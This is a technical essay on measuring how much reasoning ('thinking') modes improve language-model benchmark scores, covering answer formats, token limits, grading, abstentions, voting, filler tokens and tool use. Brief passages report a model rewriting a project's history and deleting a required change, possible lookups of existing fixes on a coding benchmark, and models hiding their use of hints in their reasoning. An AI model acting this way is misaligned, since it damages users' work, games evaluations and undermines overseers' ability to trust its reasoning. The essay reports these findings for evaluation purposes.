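The same model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points when the API also enforced an XML format by blocking any token that would break it. Some answers contained placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a result. An evaluator therefore needs to test the exact format and enforcement method that the benchmark uses.

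Even a small format effect can reverse a comparison when scores are high. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems:

| Thinking | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Free text with steps | 96.2% |
| Off | JSON | 91.0% |
| On | JSON | 94.7% |

If both runs use JSON, thinking adds 3.7 points. If the thinking-off run uses free text instead, the run with thinking scores 1.5 points lower. These differences amount to five and two problems, and could easily be due to chance. Still, they show that an evaluator should not compare a thinking-on score in one format with a thinking-off score in another.

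### Short answers and verbosity settings

Verbosity settings and instructions such as "be concise" can also remove visible working. At low verbosity, a thinking-off model may skip steps it would otherwise write in the answer, while a thinking-on model can still write them in its separate chain. In the example with three baselines, low verbosity could lower the thinking-off score from 40% towards 30%, which would increase the mode effect from 15 points towards 25.

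If an evaluator holds answer length fixed across both runs, the chosen length affects what is being compared, because a model with thinking off can write out its reasoning only in the answer. With short answers, the comparison is close to reasoning against no written reasoning, while with long answers it is closer to a separate chain of thought against visible working.

The best check is to run both modes at low and high verbosity. If the thinking-off score rises with longer answers while the thinking-on score stays the same, the extra text probably contains useful working. The evaluator should also report the average length of the visible answers, so readers can see whether the baseline score came from thinking-off answers of 15 tokens or 1,500.

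### Cut-off answers and grading errors

A token limit can distort the comparison in either direction. Fan's first test of Claude Haiku 4.5 with the long JSON format allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. The table shows what happened at higher limits:

| Token limit | Answers cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 | 2% | 84.0% |

Thinking was off in these runs. If an evaluator had compared the 52.5% with a thinking-on run that had enough tokens, more than 30 points of the apparent gain could have come from the thinking-off run's token limit.

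More often, the limit would hurt the thinking-on run, because it usually produces more text. Qwen3-8B averaged 11,395 tokens on AIME 2024 with thinking on and 4,062 with thinking off. A limit of 8,192 tokens for both runs would cut off many of the thinking-on responses and far fewer of the thinking-off responses. The benchmark would then understate the benefit of thinking.

The evaluator can bound this error by counting the responses that hit the limit. Suppose a thinking-on run answers 60% of the questions correctly, and another 15% of its responses are cut off and marked wrong. With a higher limit, its accuracy could be as high as 75%, assuming the completed responses stay the same. If those 15 points could change the conclusion, the evaluator should rerun the cut-off questions with a higher limit.

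A limit that applies only to thinking can be harder to notice. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with different thinking budgets. Raising the budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved accuracy by more than 6 points on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. At 256 tokens, the models often could not finish reasoning.

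In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ran out of budget and replied that it didn't know the answer. With a budget of 512 tokens, it finished its reasoning and gave a wrong answer. The first reply was complete, so checking only for cut-off answers would have missed the problem.

Grading programs can also mark correct answers wrong. Suppose a model finds that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, then checks that 462 ÷ 21 = 22. A program that takes the last number in the response as the answer will extract 22. Visible working adds more numbers that such a program could extract by mistake, so this error may be more common in thinking-off runs.

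The output format can also cause errors of this kind. Lee and colleagues first graded MATH-500 responses with a program that could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, but it missed correct answers inside some kinds of markup, which exaggerated the harm from fixed formats. When they switched to a language model that compared each response with the correct answer, the measured harm was smaller.

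Some graders require the answer in a particular place. Zhu and colleagues, for example, marked a response wrong if it had no boxed final answer. The rule applies to both modes, but responses in one mode may omit the box more often. Salah and Muneer's manual check of Grok-4.1's responses showed that grading errors can be as large as some accuracy differences between modes. An evaluator can check for such errors by regrading a sample of the responses marked wrong in each mode, without knowing which mode produced them.

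### Willingness to answer

A model can also gain accuracy by attempting more questions. If a benchmark counts "I don't know" as wrong, a lucky guess raises the score, so a thinking mode that makes the model more willing to guess may appear to improve its knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues compared six models with thinking on and off on SimpleQA and FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions often combine several facts. The models had no tools or outside sources in these runs, so search could not explain the gains. Accuracy changed as follows:

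| Model | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +21.3 points | +50.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | +7.1 points | +25.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.8 points | +15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.9 points | +2.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 points | +8.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.6 points | +9.7 points |

The thinking-off setting for the two GPT-5 models was "minimal" effort, which produced no reasoning tokens. Gemini's thinking budget was only 256 tokens, so a larger budget might have produced larger gains. Claude's prompt differed between modes because the thinking-on version included an instruction to use the whole thinking budget.

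For most of the models, the prompt asked for an answer only if the model was sure. The models' willingness to answer often changed with the mode:

| Model and benchmark | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% |
| | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | Off | 14.6% | 10.4% | 75.0% |
| | On | 64.9% | 15.4% | 19.7% |
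| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |

With thinking on, Gemini attempted many more of the SimpleQA questions, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 30.2% to 31.8%. Most of its 9.8-point gain could therefore have come from attempting more questions. The comparison isn't exact, because the extra questions may have been harder than the ones it attempted in both modes.

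Attempting more questions explains less of GPT-5's gain on FRAMES. The model attempted far more questions with thinking on, but its accuracy on attempted questions also rose, from 58% to 81%.

With thinking on, Qwen3-8B gave about the same share of correct answers but far fewer wrong ones, because it declined to answer more often. A user who needs reliable facts might value that change, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no benefit from thinking.

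### Scoring abstentions and refusals

The simplest solution is to report the correct, wrong and unanswered shares for each mode, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. If an evaluator also needs a single number, the choice of formula can decide whether thinking appears to help. Here are four ways to score Gemini's SimpleQA results:

| Score | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of all questions | 12.6% | 22.4% | +9.8 points |
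| Correct answers out of attempted questions | 30.2% | 31.8% | +1.6 points |
| F-score | 17.8% | 26.3% | +8.5 points |
| Correct minus wrong answers | −16.5 points | −25.7 points | −9.2 points |

The F-score combines the first two measures by taking their harmonic mean. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number left unanswered, then:

F-score = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

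A wrong answer therefore lowers the F-score more than an unanswered question does. The last score in the table penalizes wrong answers more heavily, subtracting a full point for each, and on that measure thinking made Gemini worse. With a penalty of about half a point, the two modes would tie. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the model's users.

The evaluator can also rerun both modes with a prompt that always asks for an answer. This shows how often the model is right when it has to guess, and largely removes the difference in how willing the two modes are to answer. It doesn't show how the model would behave for users who let it say it doesn't know, so the evaluator should report both sets of results.

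Refusals need their own category because "I can't help with that" usually reflects a safety rule, whereas "I don't know" suggests that the model lacks the answer.

Suppose a biology benchmark has 200 questions. The thinking-off run gets 100 right and refuses 20, and the thinking-on run gets 120 right and refuses 4, so the mode effect is 10 points. To see how much of that effect involves refusals, the evaluator can remove every question that either run refused. If 178 questions remain, and the thinking-off run got 99 of them right and the thinking-on run got 110, thinking adds 6.2 points on those questions. The 10 points still matter to a customer, who benefits from fewer refusals, but 6.2 points is the better estimate of how much thinking improved the answers themselves.

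## Hidden reasoning: extra computation, parallel attempts and the text itself

Hidden reasoning can raise a model's accuracy in three ways. The extra tokens give the model more computation, repeated attempts give it more chances to find the right answer, and the text of the chain stores results that later steps can use. When researchers replaced or scrambled the text in open-weight models' chains, most of the accuracy gain on two multiple-choice benchmarks disappeared. Evaluators can't run that test on closed models, and vendors' disclosures don't show which of the three ways produced a gain.

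Chain-of-thought can help a model find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 in three ways. If the chain contains the line 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, the model can use the 21 from that text in its next division. If the model solves the problem three times and gets 21, 7 and 21, it can choose the more common answer. Even if it writes only "let me work through this carefully", which contains no result, each token takes another pass through the model, and those passes may be enough for it to finish the division internally. A single chain can combine all three.

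### What outsiders can see

When an API reports that a response used 12,000 reasoning tokens, the model may have written one long chain, or it may have found the answer after 4,000 tokens and repeated itself for the other 8,000. The vendor may instead have run three attempts of 4,000 tokens each and kept the most common answer, and the bill would be the same in all three cases.

A summary of the reasoning doesn't settle the question, because the model that writes it may leave out failed attempts and repetition. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the amount of text models returned in mid-2025 with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for uncut text. Gemini models returned about 1, while OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3. For the OpenAI and Claude models with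 the lowest ratio, the returned text did not get longer when the hidden chain was longer.

Response time is a weak clue too. If a model normally generates 100 tokens per second, 12,000 tokens should take two minutes. An answer after 40 seconds could mean that three attempts ran in parallel, but it could also mean faster chips or a less busy server.

### Checking the token count

Evaluators often have to trust the vendor's token count, although the vendor earns more when the count is higher. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a dishonest vendor could exploit this by reporting more tokens than the model generated or by padding the chain with text that doesn't improve the answer.

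*CoIn* (2025), one of several proposed audits, has the vendor store fingerprints of the hidden tokens in a hash tree, a data structure that reveals later changes. A trusted third party then checks the number of tokens and whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. The audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts.

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead trained small models to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. It used reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, whose reasoning is public. In one test, 63.8% of the estimates were within 33% of the true count. An audit that imprecise might reveal, over many questions, that a vendor had doubled its counts, but it could easily miss 20% padding on one answer.

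In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and a third, statistical one. They concluded that all three depend on evidence that the vendor supplies or can influence, so a dishonest vendor could overcharge and still pass. Their experiments show that such fraud is possible but don't show that any vendor has committed it.

A stronger audit would need evidence that the vendor can't alter. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking each charge to a record signed by protected hardware or to a cryptographic proof of the computation. A simpler version with signed receipts ran at 94% to 107% of normal throughput on five models. Users would benefit only if vendors adopted the system.

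Services can also pad the visible answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, sent services each question twice, once with an added instruction that makes answers longer. The instruction has less effect if a service is already secretly lengthening its answers. Their audit flagged 7 of 15 live services. A secret instruction to elaborate could affect evaluations as well as bills, because it might add visible working to the thinking-off answers.

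### Comparing token use across vendors

Models can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same answer. Nous Research found that open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple factual questions. In one of its maths problems, which was to find the largest number of apples on any of six trees, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b used 268. Both gave the correct answer, 220, but the DeepSeek chain continued for more than 30 lines after reaching it.

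The test was small, with five factual questions, six maths problems and a few logic puzzles. Newer models may also behave differently. The reported reasoning-token counts were unreliable too. For some Claude models, the count included only the tokens in the returned version of the chain, and for some other models it was higher than the number of tokens in the whole response. Nous Research therefore relied mainly on total billed tokens.

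Because of these differences, two models that each use 5,000 tokens may not have done the same amount of reasoning. Token counts are more useful for comparing runs of the same model.

### How repeated attempts raise accuracy

The simplest way to combine several attempts is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and each answer is simply right or wrong. A vote among three attempts succeeds if all three are right or exactly two are:

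Accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

Voting adds 4.8 points here without making the individual attempts more accurate. If p were 40%, the same formula would give 35.2%, so voting would lower accuracy.

Questions with many possible answers are more favourable to voting, because wrong answers are less likely to match. The table shows the extreme case, in which no two wrong answers are ever the same and the program picks at random when all three answers differ:

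| One attempt | Vote, right or wrong only | Vote, wrong answers never match | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 49.6% | 78.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 74.4% | 93.6% |

The last column gives the upper limit on accuracy for best-of-n, a method that scores n attempts and returns the highest-scoring one. With a perfect scorer, the method fails only when every attempt is wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Real scorers make mistakes. If a scorer chose a correct answer 80% of the time when the three attempts included both right and wrong ones, accuracy would fall from 93.6% to 79.2%.

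These figures are for one question, and a benchmark average can behave differently. Suppose a model averages 60% because it gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 30% of the time. If each answer is either right or wrong, a majority vote among three answers raises accuracy on the first half to 97.2% and lowers it on the second to 21.6%. The average falls slightly, to 59.4%.

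In practice the gain can be large, as with the nineteen points that repeated attempts and a learned scorer added to o1's AIME score.

### "Pro" modes

Some commercial modes use this kind of extra work and return a single answer. OpenAI told developers that a high effort setting makes a model think longer in a single turn, while o1-pro used techniques that went beyond longer thinking. OpenAI did not name those techniques, and on its *o3-pro* page it says only that the model "uses more compute to think harder".

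OpenAI has been more specific about later models. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning extra computation that runs side by side while the model handles a request. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro the same way and says it is "the same underlying model" as GPT-5.5.

In GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, developers can select pro mode separately from effort. OpenAI bills all the tokens that go into the final answer at the model's standard rate, but its guide doesn't explain how pro mode combines the work. The system might use voting, score the attempts, or have the model read several drafts and write a new answer, which could be right even if every draft was wrong.

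Because mode and effort are separate settings, an evaluator can run standard and pro modes at both low and high effort. The four scores show how much pro mode adds at each effort level. If a model also accepts pro mode with effort "none", that run would show what pro mode's extra work achieves without reasoning tokens.

The evaluator can also compare pro mode with a vote among several standard-mode answers. If standard mode uses 6,000 tokens per question and pro mode uses 30,000, five standard attempts use as many tokens as one pro answer. Pro mode has an accuracy advantage over voting at equal token use only if it scores higher than a vote among those five.

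OpenAI also offers a multi-agent feature similar to the "Ultra" level mentioned earlier. Its helper agents can work on different parts of the task, so a gain may come from dividing the work as well as repeating it.

### Thinking-off attempts at equal cost

A thinking-on answer usually uses more tokens than a thinking-off answer, so comparing one of each gives the thinking-on run more computation. A fairer control generates several thinking-off answers that together use the same number of tokens, then takes a vote among them.

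In the worked example without tools, the model scores 40% with thinking off and 55% with it on. If a thinking-on answer uses 6,000 output tokens and a thinking-off answer uses 1,200, the evaluator can make five thinking-off attempts per question with the same number of tokens. If a vote among those attempts scores 46%, thinking adds 9 points over the best alternative use of those tokens that the evaluator has tried, rather than 15 points over a single attempt.

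The published results for Qwen3-8B described earlier allow a rough version of this test. The table shows how many thinking-off attempts would cost about as much as one thinking-on answer, and the highest accuracy they could reach with perfect selection:

| Benchmark | One answer, thinking on | One answer, thinking off | Thinking-off attempts at equal cost | Limit with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
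| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 24.0% | About 3 | 56.1% |
| MATH-500 | 92.8% | 82.9% | About 5 | Over 99.9% |
| GPQA | 59.1% | 47.9% | About 5 | 96.2% |

The limits assume independent attempts and an equal chance of success on every question. If some questions are harder than others, the true limits are lower.

On AIME, even perfect selection among three thinking-off answers would not match the thinking-on score. The difference is only about two of the 30 problems, but no real selection method is perfect, so repeated attempts alone probably can't explain the gain. On the other two benchmarks, the scores that perfect selection would reach are too high to show whether repeated attempts could explain the gain. GPQA's is especially inflated because the questions are multiple choice, and a perfect selector would always pick a lucky guess when there was one. An evaluator would have to run voting on those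 benchmarks to learn what it achieves.

Even when the two runs use the same number of tokens, parallel attempts finish sooner, but each one has to process the question again. Voting works poorly for essays or computer programs, because two good answers rarely match word for word. Those tasks need a scoring method, and the comparison should include the computation it uses.

A model can also retry a problem within one chain of thought. Unlike separate attempts, each retry can build on what went wrong earlier. If thinking is more accurate than voting across separate attempts with the same total compute, this may be part of the reason.

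### Filler tokens

Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no benefit when they replaced commercial models' chains of thought with filler, as Wei and colleagues had found with a row of dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau and colleagues, confirms that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. But the paper's specially trained models, described earlier, could use filler to match a chain of thought on certain tasks.

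Some newer models benefit from filler without that training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, cite tests by Greenblatt in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. Their own experiments used open-weight models and put the filler between the question and the answer. The tasks included adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died, adding two elements' atomic numbers, and solving a short system of equations.

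| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5, thinking suppressed | 39% | 48% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5, thinking suppressed | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so its results are the most relevant to thinking modes. Its accuracy on the equations also rose on the attempts where it wrote the filler itself, from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25.

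Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the models used the filler. They copied the internal data that DeepSeek V3 had stored at the dots for one question into the same positions for another. On the task with one fact and a number, the model then gave the first question's answer 13% of the time with 100 dots. More often, the copied data made that answer more likely without making it the model's first choice. The internal data at the dots therefore held information that affected the answer, even though the dots themselves were identical for every question.

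A written chain of thought allows a model to take more steps in sequence, while filler mainly allows it to do more work in parallel. A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers. It can work on the question at several dots in parallel, but a result from the last layer can't return to the first unless the model writes it as text, which becomes input for another full pass. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered directly. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

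Filler doesn't always help. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, it gave no benefit when placed before the question, and scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on one task but not on addition.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports even larger differences between types of filler. It tested Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication with 17 types. With ten solved examples in the prompt, the model scored 90.6% without filler. Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. The paper concludes that some filler does more than add computation and also changes the model's behaviour, so a bad result with one type doesn't show that extra computation is useless.

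These gains came from short, artificial tasks and levelled off or shrank as the filler got longer, so they are a poor guide to what 10,000 extra tokens would do on a difficult science question. But they show that an evaluator can't assume meaningless tokens contribute nothing, particularly with recent models. If an API lets the evaluator turn thinking off, they can test this by adding filler to the prompt and asking for only the answer.

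### Replacing the text

Experiments that change a chain's text give more direct evidence about its value. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and two sizes of gpt-oss. It built on earlier tests in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains short.

Each model first wrote a full chain of thought for each multiple-choice question. The researchers then gave the model increasing portions of that chain (the first 10%, the first 20% and so on), ended the thinking section after each portion, and had the model answer immediately. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 31% to 42% with no chain and 49% to 73% with the full chain. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions across 14 subjects, they scored 40% to 50% with no chain and 61% to 79% with the full chain.

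To separate the effect of the text from the effect of its length, the researchers also inserted other material of equal length. The table gives the range of changes across the models and benchmarks:

| Inserted text | Change from no chain |
|---|---|
| The model's own full chain | +18.1 to +33.1 points |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 points |
| A chain for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 points |
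| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 points |

Most of the gain therefore depended on coherent text about the right question, not just a long passage in the style of reasoning. The shuffled chains may have helped because they still contained useful words and numbers, possibly including the answer.

The test with random tokens may underestimate the benefit of extra computation. The tokens came from anywhere in the model's vocabulary, and Brauer and colleagues found that disorderly filler worked less well than dots or counting. A row of dots would have been a better test of computation alone, but dots would have to add far more than the random tokens did to account for the 18 to 33 points.

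The results also don't show that every step in a chain was useful. Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the chain, where a model is more likely to have stated its conclusion. A model that reads "so the answer is C" can choose C without using the earlier steps again. Those steps may have been essential when the model first wrote the chain, but this experiment can't show which ones were.

More reasoning sometimes turned correct answers into wrong ones. On GPQA Diamond, the models answered 7% to 11% of questions correctly with no chain but incorrectly with the full chain, compared with 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro. A net gain of 25 points could therefore combine 34 points of new correct answers with 9 points of new errors. Formatting caused some of the losses. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped over the last tenth of its chains because 27% of them used a boxed-answer format that biased the model towards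 option A.

### Cutting the reasoning short

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on maths problems. The researchers prompted the models to reason in code, in plain-language comments, in both, or in an ordinary chain of thought, or to answer without reasoning. They measured how many tokens each model normally used under each instruction, then limited the model to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

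At some limits, the models did much better when told not to reason:

| Model | Share of normal tokens allowed | No reasoning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |

Grok was an exception. It still scored 83% with a chain of thought at 10% of its normal tokens, and 97% at 70%.

Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete chains mislead the models, for example by setting up a calculation that the models then have to finish by guessing. A simpler possibility is that the token limit cut off the final answers. Answering directly takes few tokens, so even a tight limit may leave room for the answer. The paper doesn't report how often answers were cut off.

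Ballon and colleagues avoided this problem by making the models answer after every cut. Accuracy generally rose as the models received more of the chain, so a partial chain usually helped. They used different models and easier answer formats than *Broken Chains* did, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But until someone counts the missing answers, the large losses in *Broken Chains* are weak evidence that partial reasoning misleads a model.

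The experiment also relied on prompts to stop the models from reasoning, which doesn't always work. The sample was probably small, since the reported percentages all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 30.

### When the chain causes the answer

If damaging a chain lowers accuracy, it is tempting to conclude that the model needed the chain. That doesn't follow, because damaged text can mislead a model that would have done well with no chain at all. Suppose a model gives these results:

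| Run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 50% |
| Intact chain | 75% |
| Damaged chain | 20% |

Damaging the chain lowers accuracy by 55 points, but removing it lowers accuracy by only 25, so the other 30 points are harm from the damaged text. An evaluator who skipped the run with no chain would credit the reasoning with 55 points instead of 25. Ballon and colleagues' results include a real case of such harm, in which a chain for the wrong question left accuracy as much as 18.4 points below the score with no chain.

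They also gave models the beginning of a weaker model's chain that had led to a wrong answer. On GPQA Diamond, when models had to answer immediately after the first 80% of such a chain, they repeated the wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time. When they could continue reasoning first, the rate fell to between 30% and 57%. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, because different models often make the same mistakes. The drop with further reasoning is better evidence than the rates alone, and it shows that models can recover from some bad text if they can keep reasoning.

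A benchmark average can hide the opposite problem, in which a chain is essential on some questions and useless on others. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions that a model always gets right and 30 hard ones that it never gets right without a chain. With a chain, it solves 24 of the hard questions, which raises its accuracy from 70% to 94%. Every correct answer on the hard questions depends on the chain, but because removing the chains changes the result on only 24 of the 100 questions, the average could suggest that most of the reasoning has no effect on the answers.

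Real models show a similar contrast. In *Broken Chains*, every model scored at least 79% on GSM8K's school maths problems under every instruction, even when told not to reason. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 3% to 10% on problems from the HMMT tournament when told to answer directly. Nous Research found that reasoning models used hundreds of tokens on average for easy questions such as the capital of Australia. An evaluator should therefore report the effect of a chain separately for questions that the model can usually solve without one and questions that it can't. The evaluator should use one set of runs to sort the questions and another to measure the effect.

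A chain of thought that improves the answer may still not fully describe how the model reached it. Ballon and colleagues leave that question open. Brauer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that used hints in the prompt often disclosed this less than 20% of the time. In Brauer and colleagues' own filler experiments, the models carried out several steps of a calculation while the text showed only dots.

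As with safety monitoring, a chain of thought is better evidence when the model can't solve the problem without it. When the reasoning stays inside the model, researchers need access to its internal data, which users of a closed API can't get. In the filler experiments, Brauer and colleagues decoded that data and recovered the hidden intermediate values with 82% to 94% accuracy.

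## Tool use during reasoning

Even when a model has the same tools with thinking on and off, thinking can change whether it calls a tool, how many calls it makes and whether it notices a bad result. Part of a thinking mode's gain can therefore come from how the model uses its tools. Thinking can also add less when tools are available, because reasoning and tools can help with some of the same problems. On the 2025 AIME maths exam, raising the effort level of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from low to high added 42 points without tools but only 25 with them.

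### One request, step by step

Suppose a benchmark asks how many days passed between two historical events, and the model has a search engine and a code interpreter. With thinking on, the request might go like this:

1. The model reasons that it needs both dates and writes a search call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the query.
2. The model stops generating. A program runs the search and adds the results to the conversation.
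3. The model reads the results, notices that one source uses the Julian calendar and the other the Gregorian, and searches again.
4. The model writes a few lines of code to subtract the dates, and the program returns a number.
5. The model checks that the number is plausible and answers.

With thinking off, the model may go straight from the question to a search and from the first results to the code, without noticing the calendars. The tool instructions in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) require the model to write out its complete reasoning before any tool call in thinking mode, and otherwise to go directly to the call or the answer.

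According to OpenAI, GPT-6 models can keep reasoning or call other tools while a slow tool runs, so the steps need not happen in strict order.

The model also needs its earlier reasoning at later steps. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all of it when a conversation uses tools, but may not do so when a program passes tool results as ordinary user messages. DeepSeek recommends its non-thinking mode for such programs.

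ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that preserving a model's hidden reasoning between requests can substantially raise its score on a benchmark of interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at max effort with a program that carried forward only the notes the model selected. It scored 99.9% at high effort, a lower level, with a program that preserved its hidden reasoning. The second program also compressed long conversations, so preserved reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

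### How thinking changes the calls

A model with a code interpreter doesn't always use it when it should. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* found in 2024 that GPT-4o tended to multiply small numbers in text and large ones with code. On problems of medium difficulty, it often answered without code and got the answer wrong. A thinking mode could raise accuracy on these problems just by getting the model to run code.

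Thinking can also change the number of calls a model makes. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that the average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 as effort increased. These tasks ran in the original environment, so some of the extra calls may have been attempts to look up the existing fix. Less reasoning can also lead to more calls, as it did for GPT-5.6-luna with reasoning off.

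Some of the extra work at higher effort is checking. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 6.6 checks at the lowest effort and 12.3 at the highest on tasks it passed at both levels. On tasks it failed at both, it averaged 4.3 and 5.5. The extra checks did not change the result on any of these tasks. Extra work can also cause a failure. At max effort, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 rewrote a project's history and removed a change that the grader required, while its lower-effort run passed.

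In a consumer app, switching to thinking mode may also change how the tools work. DeepSeek's app looks up sources once in non-thinking mode but lets the model search repeatedly in thinking mode, so a user who compares the two modes is also comparing two search systems. DeepSeek found that repeated searching gave better answers, particularly on complex questions. An earlier version of the app retrieved sources only once in either mode, and its reasoning option had no significant advantage over the standard one on *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a test of Chinese web research.

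The number of tool calls, like the number of reasoning tokens, is an outcome of the run, not a setting. When tools are available, the effect of reasoning therefore includes any benefit from better searches and better code. An evaluator who forces the runs with and without reasoning to make identical calls measures a narrower effect that excludes this benefit.

### Published scores with and without tools

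The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an unusually complete set of scores for three effort levels, each with and without tools. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields.

| gpt-oss-120b | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High | Gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | Missing | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% | 42.1 points |
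| AIME 2025, tools | Missing | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% | 25.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Missing | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 13.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond, tools | Missing | 68.1% | 73.5% | 80.9% | 12.8 points |
| HLE, no tools | Missing | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 9.7 points |
| HLE, tools | Missing | 9.1% | 11.3% | 19.0% | 9.9 points |

On AIME, tools added 22.5 points at low effort but only 5.4 at high effort, where the model already solved 92.5% of the problems without them. The interaction between effort and tools is therefore −17.1 points, whereas it was positive in the earlier worked example. On GPQA and HLE, the gain from effort was almost the same with and without tools.

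The pattern is different for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which gained more from tools at high effort than at low effort. On HLE, tools added 2.1 points at low effort and 6.4 at high effort. On Codeforces, a programming contest with chess-style ratings, tools lowered the model's rating by 115 at low effort and raised it by 286 at high effort. If the drop isn't noise, adding a component can hurt, contrary to the assumption used earlier to set bounds.

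*DeepSeek-V4* reports some of the thinking-off scores that are missing for gpt-oss. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can repair software.

| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, no tools | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| HLE, tools | Missing | 44.7% | 48.2% |
| BrowseComp, tools | Missing | 80.4% | 83.4% |
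| SWE-bench Verified, tools | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tools | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

Thinking at max effort adds 30 points on HLE without tools. The exact gain with tools is unknown because the score with tools but without thinking is missing. If neither tools nor more thinking ever lowers accuracy, that score lies between 7.7% and 44.7%, so max-effort thinking with tools adds between 3.5 and 40.5 points. On the two benchmarks where the model had tools in every mode, thinking added 7.0 and 8.8 points, but those tasks are too different from HLE to narrow this range.

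Even the 30-point gain is only partly due to thinking, because DeepSeek changed other settings too. It allowed 8,000 tokens of context with thinking off and 384,000 at max effort, and it used a different prompt for maths tasks at max effort.

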